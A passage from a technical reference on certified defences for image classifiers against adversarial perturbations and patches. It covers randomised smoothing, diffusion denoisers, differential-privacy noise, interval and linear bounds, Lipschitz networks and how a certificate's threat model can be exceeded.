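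Suppose F answers "dog" on a share p of the noisy copies of the clean image x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud to x + v. Any particular noisy image z then becomes more or less likely, by the factor

exp((v · (z − x) − ‖v‖²/2) / σ²).

This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v. The classifier that loses the most "dog" answers therefore answers "dog" on exactly the images that the shift makes least likely. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to v, and beyond that surface it always gives the wrong answer.

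In any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the clean image. After the shift, this worst classifier still answers "dog" with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖v‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the answers correct, and the majority holds. A change of length 1.5 could leave only 25%.

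The proof covers every function that assigns labels to images, including ResNets, transformers and classifiers with random answers. Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius is the largest possible without further assumptions. For any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same p gives a different majority answer.

### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

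1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, for example 100,000, and count how many receive that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The usual choice is α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

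If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.99. The second step needs new copies because the label was chosen for being the most common in the first batch.

The certificate is therefore a weaker kind of guarantee than a mask certificate. On any image, the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, describes even this error rate as unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute.

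The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies agree, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 very slowly. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Even a classifier that never makes a mistake cannot exceed these values. The limit grows in proportion to σ, but more noise makes the copies harder to recognise. High-resolution images tolerate more noise than small ones, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise partly averages out.

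An operator who needs only the label can use fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to classify ImageNet pictures in 0.15 seconds each, with 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The program abstains if the vote is too close to identify the most likely class reliably. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A change slightly shorter than the certified radius may reduce the leading class's share to just over half of the answers. G's label is then still correct, but the program may abstain, which makes the procedure more like certified detection than certified recovery against such attacks. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the random seed in advance can design the image for those particular noisy copies, and the probability calculation no longer holds.

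### Why the radius does not cover a patch

Placing a white 32×32-pixel patch on a black area changes 3,072 colour values by 1 each, so the change has a length of √3,072, or about 55. This is nearly 50 times the example radius of 1.16. On a medium-grey area, the change made by a patch of black and white pixels still has a length of about 28. Even turning a single black pixel white exceeds the radius, because it changes three values by 1 each and so has a length of √3, or about 1.73.

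Adding more noise does not solve the problem, because the amount needed would make the picture unrecognisable. Reaching a radius of 55 with 100,000 unanimous copies would require a σ of about 14.5, which is more than 14 times the difference between black and white.

At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of σ√150,528, or about 194, which is much longer than a patch attack. But the noise spreads over all directions, and its standard deviation in any single direction is only 0.5. The patch moves the image by 110 standard deviations in one direction, so the noisy copies of the original image hardly overlap with those of the patched image.

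The radius is also small when the attacker changes every value in the image by the same amount, because a length of 1.16 then allows a change of only 0.003 per value. This is about three quarters of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing every value by one step has a length of 1.52, so the certificate does not cover it, but it does cover changing any half of the values by one step.

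An operator who expects both kinds of attack also needs a patch certificate, but neither certificate covers a patch combined with slight changes elsewhere in the image.

### Noise that ordinary networks cannot handle

The proof holds for an off-the-shelf network, but the radius is usually zero. A standard network isn't trained on heavy noise, so it misclassifies most noisy copies. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied randomised smoothing directly to a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 12%, and only 4% of images were certified at a radius of 0.5.

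Cohen and colleagues train the network on images with the same amount of noise that the defence adds. This raised ResNet-50's certified robust accuracy to 49% at radius 0.5, but the owner has to retrain the network for each noise level.

Denoised smoothing leaves the network unchanged and puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of it:

noisy copy → denoiser → base classifier → vote.

In the proof, F is the denoiser and the classifier together, so the certificate is valid however well the denoiser works. The denoiser has to remove only the noise that the defence added, not the attacker's change.

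Salman and colleagues first train the denoiser to reproduce the clean image from a noisy copy. They then adjust it so that the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. This second step needs access to the classifier's internals, so for a classifier behind a commercial interface, they use public networks as stand-ins during training. At radius 0.5, ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 4% to 33% with access to its internals and to 31% without. They also applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

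### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so they learn to denoise images at many noise levels. At step t, the model expects an image multiplied by √aₜ with noise of variance 1 − aₜ. The defence therefore finds the step for which

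σ² = (1 − aₜ) / aₜ,

multiplies the noisy copy by √aₜ and runs the model once.

Diffusion models usually represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. Carlini and colleagues therefore halve a radius measured on that scale to make it comparable with other results.

A single denoising step works better than the usual sequence of random steps. The full sequence produces sharper images, but it tends to add details that belong to another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an unmodified vision transformer correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by an ordinary diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

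For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a vision transformer of 305 million. Neither needed further training. The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. For each radius, it uses the noise level with the best result:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) | not reported |
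| PixelDP | 16% (33%) | not reported | not reported |
| Custom denoiser | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | not reported |
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Best earlier result | 57% | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |

The original summary of Cohen and colleagues attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, but this is impossible because the number of samples limits the certified radius at that noise level to 1.91. The 44% clean accuracy that Carlini and colleagues list is for the network with σ = 1.

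The improvement at radius 0.5 is 14 points over the best earlier method, but the denoiser accounts for only part of it, because BEiT is much larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data. The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3.0, the diffusion method certified 13.1% and the best specially trained classifier 23.4%, probably because the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image when little of it remains visible.

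### Improvements since 2022

Even a good denoiser makes mistakes. Write e for the actual noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ê for the model's estimate. The classifier then receives

x + σ(e − ê)

instead of the clean image x. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the noise that produces the most damaging errors. They claim the best certified results to date on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their remedy requires fine-tuning, so it does not help the owner of a fixed classifier.

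Another approach chooses the noise level, σ, separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ stays constant within the certified region. Otherwise, an attacker could change the noise level along with the image. The defence therefore uses randomised smoothing twice, once to choose σ and once to classify. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

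The comparison on ImageNet is less favourable than their headline gains suggest:

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
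| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but the plain diffusion method with σ = 0.5 beats both without fine-tuning. An adaptive method is useful mainly to an operator who wants one model for both small and large radii. The plain method's results are about 2 to 3 points lower than those Carlini and colleagues reported for σ = 0.5, so small differences between papers mean little.

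*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts a text-to-image model into a denoiser for CLIP, a newer kind of classifier, without using any of its training data. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) drop the separate classifier and classify with the diffusion model itself. They certify over 70% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 65.5% for the best model of Carlini and colleagues, but their method does not protect an existing network.

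### Residual networks and transformers at equal noise

Carlini and colleagues tested two classifiers behind the same denoiser on CIFAR-10. One was a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10. The other was a base-size vision transformer with 87 million, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With σ = 0.25, the results were:

| Classifier | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
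|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unmodified | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% |
| Vision transformer, unmodified | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% |

The unmodified transformer leads by 5 to 7 points in certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to its greater tolerance of errors left by denoising. Fine-tuning on denoised images shrinks the lead to less than 3 points and reverses it at radius 0.75. Training with masks had a similar effect on the gap between the two architectures under PatchCleanser.

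A better denoiser also closes the gap. With a single denoising step at σ = 0.5, the unmodified Wide-ResNet recognised 64.0% of the images and the transformer 71.6%. When Carlini and colleagues used a method that runs the diffusion model 35 times per image, the figures rose to 73.0% and 73.1%. The transformer's advantage may therefore come more from its size and pretraining than from attention. Carlini and colleagues tested only BEiT on ImageNet, so their study does not show whether the same is true there.

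### Noise inside the network

PixelDP, which Lécuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is older than the radius formula above and derives its certificate from differential privacy. This is a mathematical standard, developed to protect individual records in a database, that limits how much a small change in the input can affect a random output. A random procedure M satisfies it for changes up to length L if, for every set T of possible outputs,

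Pr[M(x) in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in T] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the outputs for x and x′ apart. Further processing of the output cannot weaken this guarantee. The designer can therefore add noise after an early layer and use an ordinary network after the noise, provided that no skip connection carries information around it.

The amount of noise depends on the early layer's sensitivity, meaning the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two images. With a sensitivity of 1 and bell-curve noise, PixelDP requires

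σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The image is certified for length L if the score of the top class is greater than e^(2ε) times the highest rival score, plus (1 + e^ε)δ.

A common setting is ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the top class has probability p and a single rival has the rest, p must be above 0.903, and the certified length is then 0.39σ. At p = 0.903, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.30σ, more than three times as much. *Position* (2025) describes their worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to derive such certificates.

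In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine where the noise can enter a transformer. Standard attention has no fixed sensitivity limit if its inputs can take any value. They therefore add the noise just before the first attention layer, after the linear step that turns image patches into tokens. After every training update, they rescale this step to keep its sensitivity at 1.

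With the noise placed after the first attention layer instead, accuracy on SVHN stayed the same at every noise level. Without a sensitivity limit, the network can learn to make its signal large enough to drown out the noise, so the constant accuracy is not evidence of robustness, and these models have no certificate.

PixelDP also allows Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. With this noise at L = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, a small transformer barely learned, reaching only 28.9% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 reached 85.3%. Yan and colleagues traced the problem to how PixelDP estimates sensitivity for Laplace noise. PixelDP adds up the absolute values of all weights attached to an input colour channel, which comes to 3,072 weights in this transformer. But each pixel belongs to one square, so only one sixteenth of those weights apply to it. Rescaling by the inflated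 estimate makes the signal far too weak compared with the noise.

An exact calculation raised accuracy to 70.8%. Limiting the stretch in L2 length instead, as PixelDP does for bell-curve noise, raised it to 85.5%. The original Laplace certificate does not apply to this second repair, so Yan and colleagues adapted an existing result to certify it. The noise required by the new certificate does not grow with the number of values in the layer, but its standard deviation must still be 1.47 times that of bell-curve noise, so bell-curve noise remains the better choice for L2 attacks.

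Adding noise directly to the image is better still. Yan and colleagues trained the same small transformer on CIFAR-10 twice, once with noise on the image and once with the repaired Laplace noise inside the network. Accuracy was almost the same, at 81.6% and 81.1%, but at a radius of 0.05, noise on the image certified 75.8% of the images and noise inside the network certified 51.7%. Noise inside the network also requires retraining and access to the network's layers, so it has no advantage for someone who wants a wrapper against L2 attacks.

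The study includes further comparisons between architectures, but they measure accuracy under noise, not certified accuracy. With bell-curve noise and L = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 83.0% and the small transformer 70.2%. The transformer has far fewer parameters and started from random weights, which probably explains much of the gap. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues placed the same noisy front end before two pretrained networks:

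| Network | Without noise | L = 0.1 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, convolutional | 77.8% | 73.7% | 50.9% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 81.1% | 77.0% | 51.8% |

At L = 0.1, both networks lost about 4 points. At L = 1, the transformer lost slightly more, and its initial lead had almost disappeared.

### Samples and seconds

Certification is far more expensive than with masks. PatchCleanser checks 666 masked pictures for the 32-pixel patch, while randomised smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. The published times per image are:

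| Method and dataset | Copies | Seconds | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Cohen and colleagues) | 100,000 | 110 | RTX 2080 Ti |
| Diffusion denoiser, CIFAR-10 (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | 14.1 | RTX 4090 |
| Multiscale, CIFAR-10 (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | 20.2 | RTX 4090 |
| Dual smoothing, CIFAR-10 (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | 22.6 | RTX 4090 |

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on ImageNet with BEiT, using an A100 processor and batches of 32. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, 10,000 noisy copies take about 8 minutes. If it is the time for each copy, they take more than 4 hours. Timing a few batches before planning a full test would show an operator which estimate is closer.

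Better statistical methods can give stronger guarantees from the same noisy copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the confidence bounds for a noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet without adding computation. Other methods use fewer copies for easy images or reuse results from a related classifier. *RRISE* (2026) points out that these methods reduce the average computation but still need noisy copies of every new image.

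Larger speedups usually come with a drawback. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, but its method needs access to the network's internals because it calculates how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times as fast as diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, but it certifies fewer images than they do.

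*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces certification to a single pass through the network by predicting what the full procedure would find. The guarantee is then only marginal, meaning it limits the share of wrong certificates across many images but not the risk for any particular image, which ordinary randomised smoothing does limit.

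## Computing bounds inside the network

An image can also be certified by using the network's weights to bound how far an attack can move the class scores, instead of comparing its predictions on masked or noisy copies. This requires full access to the network and usually special training, but the guarantee is deterministic, and some networks built this way can classify and certify an image in a single pass.

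### Following intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. At the input, these limits describe the threat model. For a patch at a known position, the limits are 0 and 1 for each colour value inside the patch, and both equal the true value outside it.

Write c for the midpoint of each interval and r for half its width. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

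c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Most convolutional networks follow such a layer with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both limits. The proof succeeds if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other score.

Suppose one pixel x, between 0 and 1, feeds two neurons with the values 2x + 1 and 2x. ReLU leaves both unchanged. The lead of dog over cat is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 1. The first neuron's interval runs from 1 to 3 and the second's from 0 to 2. Subtracting them gives a lead between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, so the method can't certify the image, although no attack can change the answer. The lead could only be −1 if x were 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other, but the intervals don't record that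 both neurons depend on the same pixel.

This error grows with depth. Suppose two neurons have values between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Applying the same layer again restores the original values, so the true range returns to −1 to 1 after every second layer, but the computed intervals widen by a factor of √2 in each layer. They are 32 times too wide after 10 layers and more than 33 million times too wide after 50. Real layers are less regular, and ReLU cuts off part of each interval, but in ordinary deep networks the intervals still soon become too wide to prove anything.

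### The first patch certificate

In 2018, Gowal et al. and Mirman et al. used interval bounds to train networks on their worst-case outputs, as a defence against small changes to the whole image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) extended this training to patches. The training loss uses the smallest lead over the other classes that the intervals allow the correct class, instead of the actual class scores. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The intervals start with zero width and widen gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

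The patch can be anywhere in the image, so the certification procedure calculates the intervals separately for every position and uses the smallest resulting lead. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 784 positions. Training the largest network, with 17 million parameters, on all of them would have taken about 360 hours. Chiang and colleagues instead trained it on 20 random positions per image, which took 15.4 hours, and checked every position only during certification.

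This network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified robust accuracy for the 5 by 5 patch, which covers 2.4% of the image. The reported clean accuracy for the same architecture is about 89%, presumably after ordinary training, so obtaining the certificates lowered clean accuracy by about 40 points. PatchCleanser later certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 for a patch of the same relative size.

Interval bounds work for any set of pixels the attacker may change. When Chiang and colleagues tested the same network against rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms of about 25 pixels, certified accuracy was between 25.1% and 30.7%. Column voting certifies almost nothing against low, wide patches of that area. A smaller network, trained for an attacker who may change any ten pixels, reached 25.6% certified accuracy. Masks are impractical against this attacker because the ten pixels can be scattered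 over the whole image.

Chiang and colleagues considered their defence unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The 32-pixel patch in the running example has 37,249 positions, and an interval pass needs two multiplications per layer, one for the midpoints and one for the widths. Certifying a single image would therefore take as much computation as about 74,000 ordinary passes, compared with 666 for double masking. Even with enough computing power, the intervals of a network as deep as ResNet-50 would probably be too wide.

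### Linear limits instead of constants

Linear relaxation reduces the error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two constants. In the two-neuron example, the bounds are the neurons' own functions, 2x + 1 and 2x. Subtracting them cancels x and gives the correct lead of 1.

Errors now arise only where the network is not linear. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The lowest straight line that stays above the function is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, while ReLU gives 0. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can remove this error by splitting the problem into z below zero and z above zero, because ReLU is linear in each part. However, each additional neuron it splits can double the number of cases. This search is called branch and bound.

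Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary linear layer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a self-attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but in these two multiplications both factors depend on the image, so an attacker can influence both.

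For a query value q and a key value k that both lie between 0 and 1, the usual linear limits are

qk ≥ 0, qk ≥ q + k − 1, qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k.

The second limit, qk ≥ q + k − 1, follows from (1 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 0. If q and k are both 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the limits allow any value from 0 to 0.5. Each attention score in a base-size vision transformer is a sum of 64 such products, so the errors can add up.

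The softmax then makes every attention weight depend on all the scores. Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation to attention in 2020. They split the softmax into exponentials, a division and a product, and bounded each step with linear functions, which adds some error at every step.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calculates the worst case for the whole softmax directly. The calculation uses an interval for each score and the amount that each token would contribute to the correct class's lead. The lead is lowest when the tokens with the smallest contributions have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. Only the dividing line between these groups is unknown, and 197 tokens have just 198 possible dividing lines, so the verifier can try them all.

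They tested the method on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with 16 tokens that only distinguishes zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. In selected experiments, the calculation took less than 0.1 seconds per trial, while branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. The calculation is exact only if the scores can vary independently. In a real network, they depend on the same pixels, so part of the error from the two-neuron example remains.

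### What verifiers can handle today

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers the same networks, time limits and similarly priced hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, took first place. Its results on the image networks closest to those in this reference were:

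| Networks | Dataset | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 2 and 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, 17 and 19 convolutional layers | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, 17 convolutional layers | TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, without skip connections | ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools had up to 100 seconds for each image in the first three rows. CIFAR-100 has 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes.

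The transformer tasks allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image. The networks have only two or three attention layers, compared with 12 in the base-size model, and their clean accuracy is about 60%. They also use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step, so it adds no error to a linear bound.

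The 123 proofs do not amount to a certified accuracy of 61.5%, because the benchmark's organisers had removed images that a simpler bound could already certify and images on which they found an attack. Another tool, ACT, reportedly proved all 200, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers because it contains hardly any images with a known successful attack. Ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks counted as incorrect, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. α,β-CROWN also had one result that counted as incorrect, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden attacks.

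The largest residual network in these tasks is almost the same as a standard ResNet-18. VGG-16 is much larger, with 138 million parameters, and takes full-size ImageNet images as input, so the number of parameters alone does not rule out a proof. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

Some published results cover much larger transformers but do not provide proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks GPT-2, a text model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, by multiplying an estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 led to some false guarantees, while 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller text model found none with a factor of 2. Sampling cannot rule them out, however.

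Verifying an existing ViT-B/16 against patches would be harder still. The interval for each colour value is 2/255 wide in the competition but 1 wide inside a patch, about 128 times as wide. The verifier would also have to repeat the calculation for every patch position.

### Keeping a residual network from stretching distances

A cheaper bound uses one number for the whole network. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by a length ‖v‖ never moves the vector of class scores by more than K‖v‖. One score can fall while another rises, which lets the lead between two classes change by at most √2 K‖v‖. The answer is therefore safe against every change shorter than

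R = lead / (√2 K).

With K = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the radius R is 0.141, or about 36/255, measured in L2 distance as in randomised smoothing. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the rule for other measures of distance.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known. Designers therefore multiply the constants of the individual layers, which always gives an upper bound, though it can be far larger than the true constant.

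Skip connections make this problem worse. A residual block computes x + f(x). If f has constant L, the block can stretch a distance by up to 1 + L, because the skip connection passes on the original change and f adds its own. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks. With L = 0.5 in each, the bound for all 16 is

1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657.

Even a lead of 1 would then certify a radius of only about 0.001, roughly a quarter of the smallest possible change to a single colour value. The network may stretch distances much less than this bound allows.

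A convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the skip connection but never stretches distances. It computes

x − 2Aᵀ ReLU(Ax) / ‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖ is the most by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. If x is a single number and A is 1, the layer returns x for negative values and x − 2x = −x for positive ones. Its slope is therefore always 1 or −1.

The same argument works for vectors. Between any two inputs, ReLU multiplies each component's change by some factor between 0 and 1. Writing T for the diagonal matrix of these factors, the layer multiplies the difference between the inputs by

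I − 2AᵀTA / ‖A‖².

The eigenvalues of AᵀTA lie between 0 and ‖A‖², so those of the whole expression lie between −1 and 1. Each block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does a stack of any number of blocks.

LiResNet moves the activation function out of the residual branch. The block is then a single linear step, x + Wx, so the program can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly instead of using the general bound 1 + L. For example, if W halves every vector and reverses its direction, the block's constant is 0.5, but the general bound is 1.5. Training penalises the product of these constants over all blocks. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston (2025) derives conditions on the weights that keep the Lipschitz constant of an entire residual network within a chosen limit.

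All of these designs require training a new network. Calculating the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet gives a valid bound, but it is usually too loose to be useful.

### Why attention has no fixed limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that ordinary dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. To see why, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all zero, so all three tokens get equal weight and the first token's output is 0.

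If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores for the other two become 1 and −1, which gives the token 10 more than seven times the weight of the token −10. The output jumps to about 5.8, or 58 times the change in the input. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, changing the first token by 0.01 moves the output by about 57.5, or 5,750 times as much. This factor grows roughly with the square of the token size, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

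Bounding the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite, and the colour values of an image are always bounded. Keeping the bound small through many layers is harder. Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens, but it divides each token by the spread of its values, so a tiny change becomes much larger when those values are nearly equal.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proposed L2 attention as a replacement. It scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between them and uses the same weights for queries and keys. In the example, the token 10 gets almost no weight because it is so far from 0, and the change of 0.1 moves the output by only about 0.1. Distant tokens can no longer cause large jumps, so the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs. However, the bound on this constant grows with the number of tokens, and an existing vision transformer would have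 to be retrained with the new scores.

Hu and colleagues do not use attention in *LipNeXt* because attention's Lipschitz constant is difficult to control. Their network divides the image into a grid of features, as a transformer does, but exchanges information by shifting some of the features to neighbouring positions. It also applies orthogonal matrices between the shifts, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and takes the absolute value of some features. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

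### Results on ImageNet

*LipNeXt* has the highest certified accuracy in its comparison of Lipschitz networks. The following figures are for ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, so each certified figure has its own clean accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, radius 36/255 | Clean | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
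| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

BRONet is a convolutional network whose layers also preserve distances. At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 points more than a BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so adding them might improve it. Its advantage is clearer at radius 1, where it certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet.

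The smaller radius, 36/255, is very small for a whole picture. A change of that length can move one colour value by 36 steps, but spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it moves each by less than a tenth of a step. This radius, like those from randomised smoothing, is also far too short to cover a patch.

On ImageNet at radius 1, randomised smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and BEiT certified 54.3% of the images, more than twice as many as the largest LipNeXt. The smoothing method also used networks that anyone can download, while LipNeXt models, which have up to two billion parameters, must be trained from scratch.

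The Lipschitz network takes far less computation to run after training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that one forward pass provides both the answer and the certificate. The operator divides the top class's lead by √2 K to get the certified radius, without needing noisy copies of the input or a label. Unlike a radius from randomised smoothing, this radius has no sampling error, but its proof assumes exact arithmetic and a real program rounds its results.

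## Checking what a certificate covers in use

A patch certificate holds only if the real attack stays within the threat model the certificate assumes. The defence's output doesn't show when an attack falls outside that model, so before relying on the certificate, the operator has to check the possible size, shape and number of patches, and which images it covers.

### A patch that is one pixel too wide

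In the running example, PatchCleanser's masks are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. For every 32-pixel patch, at least one mask hides it completely. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. The first mask misses its last column and the second misses its first, so no single mask hides the whole patch. The attacker may then control every first-round prediction, and the double-masking proof fails at its first step.

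The 33-pixel patch escapes at four of its 192 starting points along each axis, which amounts to about 4% of all positions in the image. A 40-pixel patch escapes at about a third of its positions. The attacker chooses the position, so even 4% is enough for the patch to escape.

The size limit applies to the image that the program masks, not to the sticker or the original photograph. If the program shrinks a photograph from 1,120 to 224 pixels, a 32-pixel patch corresponds to 160 pixels in the original. A sticker also looks about twice as wide from half the distance, so the operator should measure its apparent width at the shortest distance the system has to work at.

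Choosing a larger maximum patch size is safe but reduces the number of certificates. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues kept the real patch at 32 by 32 pixels and used masks designed for patches up to four times that area. Clean accuracy barely changed. Certified accuracy fell gradually but stayed above that of all earlier defences. Xiang and colleagues describe the effect as small.

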